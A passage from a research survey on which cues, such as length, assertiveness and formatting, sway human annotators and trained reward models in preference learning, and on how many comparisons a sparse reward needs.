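| Normal | 4.3% | 20.3% |
| Assertive | 2.2% | 24.6% |

The crowd workers' ranking was the reverse of the researchers'. The crowd workers thought the assertive answers had the fewest errors, but the researchers found the most errors in them. In contrast, making the language simpler or more complex hardly changed how often crowd workers reported factual errors.

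Crowd workers may also judge accuracy partly from their general impression of an answer. As an attention check, Hosking and colleagues sometimes showed workers answers to a different question. Workers correctly called these answers irrelevant, but they also marked them as factually wrong more often, even though being off topic doesn't make an answer false.

Wu and Aji (2023), in *Style Over Substance*, asked directly whether people would choose a wrong answer over a short or clumsy one. They had GPT-4 answer 40 general questions in 12 ways, varying length, factual errors and mistakes in English, then edited the answers by hand where necessary. The 377 crowd workers gave these ratings, on the scale used for chess players:

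| Answer | Crowd workers | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| Correct, about 100 words | 1091 | 1162 |
| Several major factual errors, about 100 words | 1025 | 892 |
| Correct, about 50 words | 970 | 1029 |
| Correct facts, poor grammar, about 100 words | 1015 | 1108 |

The crowd workers' ratings imply that a long answer with major errors would beat a short correct one 58% of the time. They also imply that a correct answer as long as the flawed one would beat it only 59% of the time. Some of the errors were obvious, such as advice to cope with stress by drinking ten cups of coffee a day and practicing "Floga", a combination of flute-playing and yoga.

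This result may reflect the workers' inattention as much as their response to cues. They often declared ties, and their ratings all stayed fairly close to the starting value of 1000, as they would if many people were answering carelessly. They agreed with the experts barely more than expected by chance (a kappa of 0.08, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement).

### Asking annotators why

These experiments would be less necessary if annotators could say which cues influenced them. In 1977 the psychologists Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson argued that people have little direct access to the causes of their own judgments. *Aligning to Illusions* (Wu, 2026) recounts one of their experiments, in which people chose among four identical pairs of stockings. They picked the rightmost pair almost four times as often as the leftmost, but they explained their choices by differences in the stockings,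 and nobody mentioned position as a reason.

Critics thought the conclusion was too sweeping. Eliot Smith and Frederick Miller replied in 1978 that researchers should ask when people can report their reasons accurately, rather than whether they ever can. Anders Ericsson and Herbert Simon argued in 1980 that people report well on what they are attending to during a task, and less well when asked for their reasons afterwards. Preference datasets usually collect annotators' reasons after the judgment.

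Wu tested how closely people's stated reasons are tied to their choices. Fifty people chose between pairs of chatbot replies and then justified each choice on a new page. Four times per person, the page presented the rejected reply as the one they had selected. In 91% of these 200 trials, the participant didn't object. One participant had chosen a reply that explained the name "morning star" through the planet Venus, but when shown the other reply, which called Lucifer a planet, praised it as specific and accurate.

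The experiment partly tests memory. Participants could no longer see both replies, and many probably had no strong preference to remember, since they agreed with the dataset's existing labels only 56.1% of the time. Some of their justifications also drew on the reply they had really chosen, so they retained something of their original judgment. Still, people can evidently write plausible reasons for choices they never made, which is another reason to be cautious about the written explanations in Community Alignment.

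Asking annotators about the reasons for a judgment can also change the judgment. Hosking and colleagues found that overall scores correlated more strongly with errors when the same annotator had just checked for those errors. A form that asks about accuracy before asking for a preference may therefore make accuracy count for more in that preference.

Researchers can also record how annotators read instead of asking them again. *Tracing How Annotators Think* (2025) adds such records to preference labels. In one example, about flavourings for beef patties, the annotator focused on an odd remark that mayonnaise is used as a weapon. Reading records are more direct evidence of attention than labels are, because a cue in a passage that nobody read can't have influenced the choice. The records don't show whether the mayonnaise remark affected the annotator's choice, or in which direction.

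### From one cue to several

A rewrite rarely changes only the intended cue. Hosking and colleagues' instruction to be cautious raised the refusal rate from 3.5% to 24%, so they had to exclude refusals from their main comparison. The remaining cautious answers tended to be shorter and to make fewer factual claims. In one of Bharadwaj and colleagues' examples of added length, the rewrite of a plain sentence about exercise also specifies 30 minutes a day and mentions cortisol. The longer version has more information and more jargon, and a reader might reject it for the jargon. Rewriting twice controls for changes that any rewrite makes, but not for changes that appear in only one version.

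Cues outside the text are easier to isolate than length or tone, because researchers can change them without changing the words. *The human-authorship halo* (2025) varied the label saying whether a human or an AI had written a literary passage. People took longer to judge when there was no label, so the label may have served as a shortcut.

Even a flawless experiment doesn't show that only a few cues matter. The annotator described earlier checks twenty-five aspects of quality and picks the response that wins on more of them. If two responses differ on only one aspect, that aspect decides the choice every time. In ordinary pairs, where all twenty-five vary independently, the same aspect favors the chosen response only 58% of the time. Twenty-five matched-pair studies, one for each aspect, could each find a very large effect.

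The experiment may create some of the preference it measures. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* argues that people often construct preferences on the spot from contextual cues. Someone comparing two answers that differ only in jargon has to judge by the jargon, and may form an opinion about it that would never have come up in ordinary annotation. Bharadwaj and colleagues offer a similar explanation for some of the differences between their matched pairs and the training data.

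Showing that a few cues drive judgments requires removing the suspected cues and measuring how much of the preference remains. Yang and colleagues' calculation, a rough version of this test, implies that the lawyers would choose the excellent text 57.0% of the time if length were balanced, down from 70.3%. This suggests that length mattered a good deal in this task, though the texts may not have differed much in other ways that the lawyers valued.

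### Experts and extra time

Wu and Aji's 20 experts preferred the short correct answer to the long one with major errors, while the crowd workers preferred the long one. The experts' ratings imply that the short answer would win about 69% of the time. "Expert" here meant someone with a master's degree from an English-speaking country. The experts judged only 200 comparisons, or about 33 per type of answer, so the size of the difference is uncertain. Expertise doesn't remove the influence of length, which also affected Yang and colleagues' lawyers, who had a median of ten years' experience.

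Those lawyers also scored texts against detailed checklists. This took a median of 4.7 minutes per text, compared with 1.9 minutes per direct comparison, and the better and longer text scored higher only 54.2% of the time. Slower judgment may have reduced the influence of length, or the checklists may have missed real differences in quality.

The evidence on time is indirect because it comes from studies that didn't have people choose between chatbot answers. *Investigating the Effects of LLM Use on Critical Thinking Under Time Constraints* (2026) found that people with enough time were better at evaluating relevance, trustworthiness and stance. In *Bias in the Loop* (2025), people checking AI suggestions spent an average of 55 seconds whether they got the answer right or wrong, and those who took longer overall "corrected" more things that weren't mistakes. But they chose their own pace,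 so the slower ones may have found the task harder. A direct test would give annotators the same matched pairs under a short and a long time limit, to see whether annotators still miss confidently stated errors when they have time to look them up.

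## What trained reward models respond to

Reward models are much easier to experiment on than people. Researchers can rescore a thousand rewritten answers in minutes, and the scores aren't affected by boredom or memory of earlier versions. But a reward model outputs only a number, so researchers still have to work out which properties of a response produced it. Those properties may not have influenced the annotators.

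### Scores that rise with length

The simplest method is to score many responses and correlate the scores with something a program can count. In *Mitigating Reward Hacking in RLHF via Bayesian Non-negative Reward Modeling*, Duan, Rong and colleagues (2026) trained a standard Bradley–Terry reward model from Gemma 2B, a small open Google model, on 40,000 preference pairs. The correlation between a response's length and its score was 0.488, so length accounted for about 24% of the variation in scores. In the model they proposed, the correlation was 0.123, so length accounted for less than 2%.

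Their model describes each response by a list of factor strengths, θ, and gives each factor one weight, Φ, for the whole dataset:

r = θ₁Φ₁ + … + θ_KΦ_K

Strengths and weights cannot be negative, and training pulls them all towards zero, so a factor tends to keep its weight only if it helps predict the labels. The reward weights are therefore close to sparse by design. Duan and colleagues report that in 25.5% of test pairs, weights near zero suppressed factors that would have ranked the pair wrongly.

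The new model's accuracy suggests that much of the length bias remains, despite the lower correlation. Duan and colleagues measured the correlation on part of RM-Bench, a benchmark that pairs a correct and an incorrect answer to each prompt, each written in three styles: short, detailed, and detailed with Markdown formatting. In "Easy" comparisons the correct answer has the more elaborate style, in "Normal" ones the styles match, and in "Hard" ones the incorrect answer is more elaborate. A reward model unaffected by style would do equally well on all three. The standard model was right in 76.4% of Easy comparisons and 33.6% of Hard ones. The new model was right in 82.9% of Easy comparisons, and its overall average implies about 36% for Hard ones, which is still worse than guessing. The gap between Easy and Hard therefore grew slightly.

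A reward model's scores can correlate weakly with length and still depend strongly on style, for at least two reasons. Style also includes formatting, and the correlation pools responses to different prompts, whereas accuracy depends on the difference between two answers to the same prompt.

### Style against correctness

Wang, Donoway and Murfet (2026), in *Patterning in Practice*, trained a larger Gemma model, with 9 billion parameters, on an open preference dataset called Skywork. They report its RM-Bench accuracy by type of prompt:

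| Type of prompt | Easy | Normal | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chat | 90.5% | 73.2% | 29.9% |
| Code | 73.0% | 52.2% | 29.1% |
| Mathematics | 88.7% | 60.6% | 21.4% |
| Harmful request, should be refused | 99.1% | 98.6% | 96.9% |
| Harmless request that sounds alarming | 96.3% | 92.2% | 74.9% |

On code, the model could barely distinguish correct answers from incorrect ones once the styles matched, so nearly all of its success on Easy comparisons came from style. On harmful requests, style made almost no difference. It is fair to say that the model relies on style when scoring mathematics, but not when scoring refusals, and a single weight on style would average the two.

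Reward models need not depend so strongly on style. Wang and colleagues reproduce results for two reward models built on the same open model, Llama 3.1 8B. The older one, trained on the Skywork data, was right in 49.3% of Hard comparisons. The newer one, trained on tens of millions of pairs, was right in 93.5% of Hard and 97.6% of Easy comparisons.

### Which training pairs teach the cue

Wang and colleagues also traced the bias to the training data. For each of 74,508 Skywork pairs, they estimated how giving that pair more weight would change the model's loss on the Easy, Normal and Hard comparisons. From these estimates they calculated weights that should make the model worse on Easy comparisons and better on Hard ones, then retrained the model with those weights. Where a weight was negative, they swapped the pair's label. Accuracy rose by 14.2 percentage points on Hard comparisons and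 fell by 14.0 on Easy ones.

The bias seems to come only partly from pairs whose chosen response was longer. Those pairs tended to receive lower weights, but the correlation between a pair's weight and its difference in word count was −0.228, which accounts for only about 5% of the variation in the weights. The correlation was weaker for every other surface feature tested. Formatting added little. The correlation for numbered lists was −0.075 overall and −0.006 among the 17,029 pairs whose responses had similar lengths. These correlations are with the weights, which indicate which pairs teach the bias, and not with reward scores.

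Wang and colleagues then tried weights based on length alone, scaled to vary about as much as their original weights. The retrained model was right in 46.3% of Easy comparisons and 72.0% of Hard ones, so it now favoured the plainer answer. Its score on RewardBench 2 fell by 9.4 points, compared with 1.5 for the original method in the same run. The researchers didn't tune the length-only version, and a milder one might have done better. But the result suggests that correcting for length can affect more than length, because the model also learns other things from the pairs in which the longer response wins.

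Refusals are one of those things. In 2,112 pairs, the rejected response was a short refusal and the chosen one was at least twice as long. These pairs had an average weight of 0.27, compared with 0.97 for all pairs, and length explained only about 60% of the difference. After retraining, accuracy on the Easy comparisons for harmless but alarming requests fell from 96.3% to 52.2%. When Wang and colleagues restored the weights of these 2,112 pairs to 1 and trained again, accuracy recovered to 83.0%. The pairs make up less than 3% of the data, so a correlation could not have shown that they mattered so much.

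### Testing an explanation by rewriting

Researchers can test whether a cue affects a reward model's score by rewriting a response to change that cue and scoring it again, as Bharadwaj and colleagues did with jargon and flattery. The rewrite may also change other attributes, as it may in experiments on people, and the method can miss cues that nobody thought to test.

*RewardExplainer* (He, Wu and colleagues, 2026) addresses the second problem by having a language model propose the cues. The language model reads two responses that a reward model has scored and suggests behaviours that might explain the difference. A rewriting step then adds each behaviour to the lower-scoring response and removes it from the higher-scoring one. A behaviour passes if the lower-scoring response's score rises and the higher-scoring response's score falls. *RewardExplainer* uses these results to train the language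 model to make better proposals.

These are the results for one target, a reward model called FsfairX:

| Source of the explanations | Passed both tests | Accuracy in predicting the reward model's preferences |
|---|---|---|
| Older method with a fixed list of attributes | 21.1% | 74.5% |
| GPT-4o | 35.6% | 74.6% |
| RewardExplainer, best version | 48.4% | 91.6% |

The first two sources predicted the reward model's preferences equally well, but GPT-4o's explanations passed far more often. Accurate prediction is no better at identifying the cues a reward model uses than the cues a person uses.

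Even the best explainer's proposals failed slightly more often than they passed. Some good explanations probably failed because the rewrites used to test them were bad. The training may also favour behaviours that are easy to edit in and out, such as a closing summary, over those that a small edit can't add, such as sound reasoning. If so, the explainer would make reward models look more superficial than they are. The explainer also proposes several explanations for every pair, so the number of proposals doesn't show how many cues the reward model uses.

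### Dividing a score among words and features

Two widely used methods, SHAP and LIME, divide one score among the parts of the input. SHAP adds the parts one at a time, in every possible order, and credits each part with its average effect on the score. Suppose a reward model gives a medical answer 1 point for naming the right drug, nothing for a dose without a drug, and 3 points for both. The dose adds nothing if it comes first and 2 points if it comes second, so SHAP gives it 1 point and gives the drug 2. These credits add up to the correct total, but they don't show that the dose earns nothing without the drug. LIME deletes words at random, rescores the damaged texts and fits a linear formula to the results. The formula doesn't show interactions either, and it relies on scores for broken sentences unlike anything in the training data.

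Oprea and Bâra (2026), in *Preference learning in shades of gray*, applied both methods to a reward model for HH-RLHF, Anthropic's crowdworker dataset. In one conversation, the user reports feeling much better when drunk. The chosen reply suggests deep breaths or mindfulness, while the rejected one welcomes the user's enjoyment of alcohol. SHAP credits the word "alcohol" with 0.72 in the chosen reply and 0.14 in the rejected one. Oprea and Bâra infer that the model responds to context and not just to keywords, which seems right for this pair. But SHAP also gives "using" exactly the same credit as "mindfulness", perhaps because the software treated a phrase as one unit and split its credit evenly. A reader would point out that the chosen reply offers an alternative to drinking, but SHAP can't list that cue because it isn't a word.

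Their broader argument is that preferences depend on combinations of cues, and that each cue has little effect alone. The correlation between being the chosen response and positive sentiment was only 0.017, and for politeness markers it was −0.007. Yet adding four simple features to the best of ten text models improved its predictions a good deal:

| Input | AUC |
|---|---|
| Text only | 0.74 |
| Text and refusal indicator | 0.76 |
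| Text and length | 0.77 |
| Text and similarity to the prompt | 0.79 |
| Text and toxicity | 0.80 |
| Text and all four | 0.84 |

The tiny correlations are weaker evidence than they look, because they compare responses across all prompts. Suppose the chosen response is always 20 characters longer than the rejected one, while lengths vary between prompts with a standard deviation of 700 characters. The correlation between length and being chosen would be about 0.014, even though picking the longer response would predict every label.

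The evidence for interactions is also incomplete. The four features' separate gains in AUC add up to 0.16, but their joint gain is only 0.10. This suggests the features overlap, although further gains also get harder as AUC rises. Oprea and Bâra's formula lets each feature interact with the text, but they report no version without those terms, so we can't tell what the interactions contribute. The improvement itself needs replication, because pairwise accuracy rose from 72% to 83%, well above what Anthropic's far larger preference model achieved on the helpfulness part of the same dataset.

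Still, the claim that no single simple cue dominates HH-RLHF is better supported than the claim about interactions. It agrees with Sharma and colleagues' regression, whose accuracy came from many features with modest weights.

### Scores built from named features

Researchers can build a reward model whose scores are sums of named parts, instead of trying to explain a finished one. In *Interpretable Reward Model via Sparse Autoencoder*, Zhang, Shi and colleagues (2025) present a design called SARM, which puts a sparse autoencoder halfway through a language model's layers. Each response activates a limited number of features from a list of tens of thousands, and the reward is a weighted sum of the active features.

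In tests with a 3-billion-parameter Llama model, Zhang and colleagues varied the number of active features per response from 48 to 240. The score on RewardBench 2 rose only from 62.0 to 62.9. A version built from an 8-billion-parameter model scored 73.6, compared with 71.8 for a conventional reward model of that size. Restricting a score to a few dozen features therefore seems to reduce accuracy very little. Zhang and colleagues didn't test fewer than 48 features, so the number needed could be much lower.

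However, 48 is the number of features active in one response. Different responses activate different features, and nothing in the training pushes the weights towards zero, so the result isn't evidence for or against the weight claim. The features may also carry more information than their names suggest. Zhang and colleagues kept the autoencoder fixed but trained the layers beneath it on the preference data, and those layers could learn to pass useful information through any available features. When the team replaced the trained autoencoder with a randomly initialised layer of the same size, the larger model still scored 68.4, so most of its accuracy evidently didn't require features with a recognisable meaning.

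The feature labels can be misleading. GPT-4o wrote them after reading texts that activated each feature. One feature with a positive weight is labelled "ethical considerations", but one of its three published examples is a stock closing line that invites further questions. If the feature mostly detected polite sign-offs, the model would be rewarding something very different from what the label suggests. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that features may not match human concepts. The weights are more trustworthy than the labels, because changing a weight directly changes the score. When the team increased the weight on one safety-related feature, scores rose for the safe responses and stayed almost the same elsewhere.

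Liu, Li and colleagues (2025), in *SparseRM*, left the language model unchanged and trained only a small scoring network on top. They chose the 128 features that were active more often in preferred responses and the 128 that were active more often in rejected ones. The network's input was how strongly a response's internal representation pointed in each of these 256 directions. On a 9-billion-parameter Gemma model, it chose the right response this often:

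| Input to the scoring network | Safety | Adversarial prompts | Truthfulness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full internal representation | 94.7% | 90.3% | 93.6% |
| 256 selected directions | 94.4% | 90.2% | 93.6% |
| Random directions | 93.0% | 88.0% | 90.7% |

Using only the 256 selected directions loses almost no accuracy, and Liu and colleagues found that accuracy fell when they used fewer. But random directions do nearly as well, and careful selection adds only one to three points. The full representation is evidently so redundant that a random sample preserves most of what these tasks need. The scoring network can also combine its inputs non-linearly, so this isn't a sparse linear reward. The tasks cover only safety and truthfulness, where a handful of concepts may well be enough, so the result can't be extended to ordinary chat, which mixes tone, layout, detail and accuracy.

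### From the model back to the annotators

Even if one of these methods proved that a reward model depends heavily on length, the annotators might have used length very little or not at all.

One reason is that a model can exaggerate a weak pattern. Suppose annotators always choose the more accurate response, and the longer response is more accurate in 60% of pairs. A reward model that cannot judge accuracy minimises its loss by scoring the longer response 0.41 higher, which corresponds to a 60% probability that it is chosen. The model then ranks the longer response first in every pair, although no annotator cared about length. Wang and colleagues cite earlier work consistent with this. Across open preference datasets, annotators chose the longer response in 56% to 63% of pairs, but the scores of reward models trained on such data correlate strongly with length. Their own results on code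 also fit, since a model that can't tell working code from broken code has to rely mostly on style.

A second reason is that the labels may not record human choices. One of Skywork's seven sources supplies 30% of its 74,508 pairs. In that source, a model trained to follow instructions wrote every chosen response, and a model without that training wrote every rejected one. Some of the rejected responses contain leftover chat markers, so a reward model could learn to detect those. Only 9% of the pairs come from HelpSteer2, an earlier NVIDIA dataset with human ratings. Zhang and colleagues trained SARM on Skywork as well, so its feature weights mostly don't reflect human taste.

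Cues might also come from pretraining. A language model may already associate tidy layout with good writing before it is trained on preference labels. The evidence is only indirect. Wang and colleagues retrained other models using the pair weights calculated for the 9-billion-parameter Gemma model. Accuracy on Hard comparisons rose by 16.0 and 13.6 points in two other Gemma models, but by only 2.8 in Llama 3.1 8B, which had started with a similar gap between Easy and Hard. If the bias came entirely from the labels, the same weights should have helped Llama about as much. Differences in training settings could explain part of the shortfall, and a difference between model families needn't come from pretraining data.

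Testing people and models on the same pairs would show how much the cues they rely on differ. RM-Bench suits this because it varies style and correctness independently. Researchers could give its comparisons to the annotators who labelled a reward model's training data, under their usual time limits. If those annotators were also right about half the time on code with matched styles, and mostly wrong when the broken code looked more elaborate, the reward model would have reproduced their habits. If they were right 80% of the time whatever the style, the model's dependence on style would not reflect how they judged.

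Such a study should compare probabilities, not just count which response wins. If a reward model scores the longer response 0.41 higher in every pair, it implies that people will choose that response 60% of the time. When they do, the model matches them perfectly, yet a count of wins would show the longer response winning 100% of the time for the model and 60% for people. Bharadwaj and colleagues came closest to this comparison. They found that people tended to prefer the shorter of two matched answers, while reward models tended to score the longer one higher. Counting wins can exaggerate a preference but is unlikely to reverse it, so the disagreement is probably real. However, the people in that study hadn't labelled the models' training data, so it can't show whether the models' preferences differed from those of their own annotators.

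To separate the effect of the labels from that of pretraining, researchers could select training pairs in which the longer response wins exactly half the time at every level of quality, then train reward models on them from several different base models. If all of these reward models still preferred longer responses, the preference would be very unlikely to have come from the labels.

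## How many comparisons a reward with few cues needs

Annotators' labels are expensive, and a reward model with thousands of weights to learn may need more of them than a developer can afford. If most of those weights are zero, fewer comparisons should be enough. Yao and colleagues assume this kind of sparsity and calculate how much it reduces the number of comparisons needed.

### The rates with and without sparsity

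In their setting, a fixed procedure turns each response into d numbers, its features, and choices follow the Bradley–Terry model or something similar. At most k of the d reward weights differ from zero, and the dataset has n comparisons. (Judges who check cues in a fixed order fall outside this setting, and how much data their rules need is a separate question.)

Yao and colleagues measure error through differences in reward. For each pair in the data, they take the estimated difference between the two responses, subtract the true difference and square the result. The error is the average over all n pairs. The smallest error that any method can guarantee is of the order of

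d / n without sparsity

(k / n) · log(d / k) with sparsity

where log is the natural logarithm, and "of the order of" means up to a factor that doesn't depend on d, k or n. Earlier work had established the first rate. The second is Yao and colleagues' main result.

The tests used Llama-3.2-1B, a small open language model that represents a response by 2,048 numbers. If 20 of these have non-zero weights, k · log(d/k) is 20 × log(102.4), or about 93, compared with 2,048 without sparsity. If we ignore the constants, the sparse reward needs about 22 times fewer comparisons for the same error. With 154 non-zero weights, k · log(d/k) is about 399, and the reward needs about 5 times fewer comparisons.

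The theorem establishes how the need for data grows with d and k, but a developer can't use it to work out whether 1,000 comparisons are enough, because the constants in its bounds are too far apart. Suppose the weights and the feature differences both have length at most 1, so that no true difference in reward exceeds 1. A model that gave every response the same score would then have an error of at most 1, so the upper bound is informative only when it is below 1. Yao and colleagues' values for the Bradley–Terry model give an upper bound with a constant of about 1,300. With 20 non-zero weights out of 2,048, that bound drops below 1 only after about 120,000 comparisons, more than many preference datasets contain. Their lower bound has a constant below 0.01, so the two bounds are more than 100,000 times apart, and real performance lies somewhere between them.

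The error in a reward estimate also does not translate directly into ranking accuracy. *Reward Learning from Best-of-N Preference Data* (2026) points out that an error reverses the ranking of two responses only if it is larger than the margin between them. A rough estimate will therefore rank responses correctly if most pairs have a clear winner, but even a good one will often be wrong if most pairs are close. The number of comparisons needed also depends on how well they link the responses. Comparing A with B and C with D, a thousand times each, provides no information about how A ranks against C unless the responses share features.

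### Why the logarithm appears

The logarithm comes from the comparisons needed to find out which features matter. In the simplest case, a judge always picks the response that wins on one of 2,048 yes-or-no features, while each of the others favours the chosen response half the time by chance. After 11 comparisons, about one irrelevant feature will still match every choice. After 20, the chance that any does is about 0.2%. Each comparison roughly halves the number of remaining candidates, so doubling the list to 4,096 features requires about one more comparison.

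If 20 features are relevant, the judge could be using any of about 6 × 10⁴⁷ sets of features. Each comparison has two possible outcomes, so n comparisons can distinguish at most 2ⁿ sets. Telling all the sets apart therefore takes at least 159 comparisons, even if the judge never makes a mistake.

In their proof, Yao and colleagues apply the same counting to noisy judges. For any one set of features, the probability that noise in the labels causes a large error falls exponentially as n grows. To cover all the sets, they add up these probabilities, which multiplies the probability for one set by at most (ed/k)ᵏ, where e is about 2.718. This factor is enormous, but the exponential fall offsets it after a number of comparisons proportional to its logarithm, k · log(d/k) + k. If the right set were known in advance, only its k weights would need to be estimated, and the error would be of order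 k/n. In the example with 20 features, having to search for the set raises the numerator from 20 to 93.

The logarithm also means that the number of comparisons needed grows slowly with the length of the feature list. A list of a million features with 20 relevant ones gives a figure of 216, a little over twice the figure for 2,048 features, although the list is nearly 500 times longer. A developer who doesn't know what annotators care about can therefore add many candidate features with relatively few extra labels, provided the annotators' preferences really do depend on only a few features.

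### The best subset and the ℓ1 penalty

One method achieves the optimal rate by fitting a separate model for every possible set of k features and keeping the one that best fits the labels. No computer could fit 6 × 10⁴⁷ models, so this best-subset method is mainly a benchmark.

The usual substitute adds a penalty to the loss:

loss + β · ( |θ₁| + |θ₂| + … + |θ_d| )

This is the ℓ1 penalty, used in a statistical method called the lasso. It adds β for every unit of weight, including the first, so a feature's weight stays at exactly zero unless moving it reduces the loss by more than the added penalty. A penalty on squared weights adds almost nothing for a tiny weight, so it shrinks weights without removing features. Standard software can minimise the ℓ1 version quickly, without knowing k beforehand.

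Yao and colleagues prove two rates for it. The slow rate, √(k · log d / n), holds however much the features overlap. At this rate, a developer needs four times as many comparisons to halve the error, instead of twice as many under the rates above. With 2,048 features and 20 non-zero weights, the slow guarantee is worse than the ordinary d/n beyond about 27,500 comparisons (again ignoring constants).

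The fast rate, k · log d / n, is close to the best possible, but it requires the restricted eigenvalue condition, which says that any change to the weights that falls mainly on a few features must noticeably change the reward differences in the data. The condition fails for features that move together. If one feature is the number of words and another the number of characters, a model can raise the first weight and lower the second with almost no effect on its scores, so the labels can't be used to tell which combination is right. Yao and colleagues use a form of the condition that, with every feature on the same scale, fails if two features have differences that correlate above 0.5. Properties of real responses often correlate that strongly.

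Even the fast rate loses much of the saving when k is fairly large. The table gives the figure to divide by n, with the saving over 2,048 in brackets:

| Non-zero weights out of 2,048 | Best subset: k · log(d/k) | ℓ1 penalty, fast rate: k · log d |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 93 (22 times) | 152 (13 times) |
| 92 | 285 (7 times) | 701 (3 times) |
| 154 | 399 (5 times) | 1,174 (1.7 times) |

The last two rows are the ones to compare with the experiments, because the ℓ1 penalty kept roughly 92 and 154 weights on real preference data.

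### Tests on preference data

In simulations with 100 features, the ℓ1 penalty's advantage over ordinary fitting was larger when there were fewer non-zero weights and when there were fewer comparisons, as the theory predicts. Yao and colleagues built sparsity into the simulated judges, so the experiment tests the method but doesn't test whether people rely on a few cues.

They then trained reward models on two real datasets: rm-static, with responses from language models, and SHP, with responses written by people. In one set of experiments, they froze Llama-3.2-1B and trained only a final layer of 2,048 weights. This setup is closest to the theorem because the features stay fixed. The ℓ1 penalty improved accuracy on test pairs by at least 3%, with its strength set by the formula 0.5/√n rather than tuned by hand.

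In the other set of experiments, Yao and colleagues trained the whole network and penalised only the last layer. Accuracy rose by 0.9% for both models in the main comparison. Across three models and two datasets, the best penalty strength raised accuracy by 0.8 to 1.3 percentage points, such as from 66.8% to 67.7% for Llama-3.2-1B on rm-static. These figures are probably slightly too high, because they tried 13 strengths and reported the one with the highest average accuracy. The theorem also doesn't cover this case. When the earlier layers can change, they can rearrange the features so that the last layer needs fewer of them, however many cues the annotators used.

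Better accuracy with an ℓ1 penalty is weak evidence that the true weights are sparse. With 800 comparisons and 2,048 weights, a model with no penalty can reproduce every training label, including the mistakes, so almost any constraint on the weights will improve accuracy. Yao and colleagues compared models with and without the ℓ1 penalty, but didn't test a well-tuned squared penalty, which would have shown how much of the improvement came from setting weights to zero rather than just shrinking them.

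A squared penalty can produce gains of this size. In *Reward Basis Decomposition for Interpreting Preference Heterogeneity*, Eldagla, Rane and colleagues (2026) compared two reward models for Community Alignment, both built on the same frozen network, which represents each response as 4,096 numbers. LoRe, an existing method, fitted 99.5% of its training labels but predicted only 61% of new ones. Their own model, which penalises the squared size of its weights, fitted 72.5% and predicted 67%. They attribute the difference to the penalty, and nothing in their model pushes any weight to exactly zero.

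The number of weights that survived the ℓ1 penalty is more direct evidence, and it doesn't suggest a small fixed k. On rm-static, the penalty kept about 4.5% of the 2,048 weights (roughly 92) with 800 comparisons and about 7.5% (roughly 154) with 3,200. On SHP, the shares were 4.2% and 7.2%. If only 20 features influenced preferences, the count should have settled near 20, give or take some false positives, but it rose by two thirds. Part of the reason is that the formula halves the penalty when the data quadruple, which lets weaker features in. But if those features had no real influence, the larger dataset should also have made them easier to exclude. A long tail of small weights would explain the rise better, though two dataset sizes can't show where the rise would stop.

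### Sparse in which features?

Sparsity belongs to a reward and a list of features together. Suppose a reward gives length a weight of 0.6 and formatting a weight of 0.8:

r = 0.6 × length + 0.8 × formatting

We can also describe the same responses by two different features, u = 0.6 × length + 0.8 × formatting and v = −0.8 × length + 0.6 × formatting. These contain the same information as length and formatting. The reward's scores don't change, but the reward is now u, so it has one non-zero weight instead of two. Conversely, a reward that depends only on length becomes 0.6u − 0.8v, which has two non-zero weights instead of one.

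The same is true with 2,048 features. Any linear reward has a single non-zero weight if we take its own direction as one of the axes, and nearly all rewards have 2,048 non-zero weights if we choose the axes at random. The theorem still has content because finding that single axis is the same task as learning the reward and takes as many comparisons. Sparsity reduces the number of comparisons only if we fix the list of features before seeing the labels and the reward happens to be sparse in those features.

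Eldagla and colleagues found this freedom in their own model, which describes each person's reward as a mixture of a few shared directions. They show that remixing those directions and adjusting everyone's weights to match leaves every prediction unchanged. The choice of mixture could make any single direction look as much or as little like "confidence" as one wanted. They therefore interpret only the final reward directions, which remixing does not change.

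The axes of a language model's internal features have little to do with the cues annotators use. A cue such as politeness may be spread over hundreds of the 2,048 numbers, and one number may respond to politeness, French and semicolons. The ℓ1 penalty kept 154 of these numbers, but annotators might have used three cues, each spread over fifty numbers, or thousands of cues that the 154 numbers summarise.

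Converting the numbers into named cues is difficult. A common method is to have a language model write pairs of responses that differ only in one concept, such as formatting, and to take the average difference between their internal representations as the "formatting direction". Eldagla and colleagues did this for six concepts, using two different models as writers. They compared the resulting directions by their cosine, which is 1 for identical directions, 0 for unrelated ones and −1 for opposites. The average cosine was only 0.67. It was 0.93 for formatting but −0.25 for repetition, although both sets of examples looked right to a reader. Sampling noise wasn't the cause, since directions from two halves of one writer's examples had a cosine of about 0.95. The reward's weight on repetition could therefore change from positive to negative depending on which model wrote the examples.

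Named cues also overlap. Eldagla and colleagues' library of eleven concepts amounted to only about 3.5 independent directions by one standard measure, and "safety" and "values" had a cosine of 0.98. When two cues are correlated in a dataset, the variance of each estimated weight grows by a factor of 1/(1 − ρ²), where ρ is the correlation. At a correlation of 0.98, it takes about 25 times as many comparisons to estimate either weight as precisely as if the cues were unrelated. At 0.5, it takes only a third more.

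Yao and colleagues' main error measure does not detect this problem because it depends only on reward differences. If safety and values nearly always coincide in the data, a reward that puts all its weight on the wrong one will still have a measured error close to zero. Chance patterns in the labels may affect which cue in a correlated group the ℓ1 penalty keeps.

### Asking people which features mattered

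A comparison provides at most one bit of information. An annotator who could name the 20 relevant features in a list of 2,048 would provide about 159 bits in one answer, leaving only the weights to learn. Peng, Sun and colleagues (2024) tested a small version of this idea in *Pragmatic Feature Preferences*.

Their main task is choosing between mushrooms that vary in texture, colour, shape, height, weight and smell. In an ordinary query, the person says which of two mushrooms is better. In a feature query, the person also says which has the better colour, the better smell and so on. Peng and colleagues then have the person describe which features mattered, and assume that any feature left out was irrelevant to that choice.

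This assumption lets them create extra training pairs. Suppose a person prefers a green mushroom to a red one and mentions only colour. Then swapping the mushrooms' weights, smells, or both should not change the preference. If the mushrooms differ on all six features, the five unmentioned ones can be swapped in any combination, which turns one labelled comparison into 32. If the person mentions three features, the total is 8, and if all six matter, there is nothing to swap. The method therefore helps most when the reward depends on few features.

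The simulations by Peng and colleagues support this. They used rewards in which one, three or all six features mattered. In all three cases, feature queries combined with descriptions needed fewer comparisons than ordinary queries to reach an accurate reward, and the advantage was largest with the sparser rewards. Each addition also helped on its own. But the simulated people always named the right features, and picking out one relevant feature from six takes less than three bits, so the experiment provides little evidence about lists of thousands.

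A second task used descriptions of flight preferences that people had written in an earlier study. The flights had eight features, such as price, airline and number of stops, and one participant wrote "i want the longest stop and the fewest number of stops". GPT-4 converted each description into a list of relevant features. Across 20 reward functions, using these lists with comparisons still led to better rewards than using comparisons alone.

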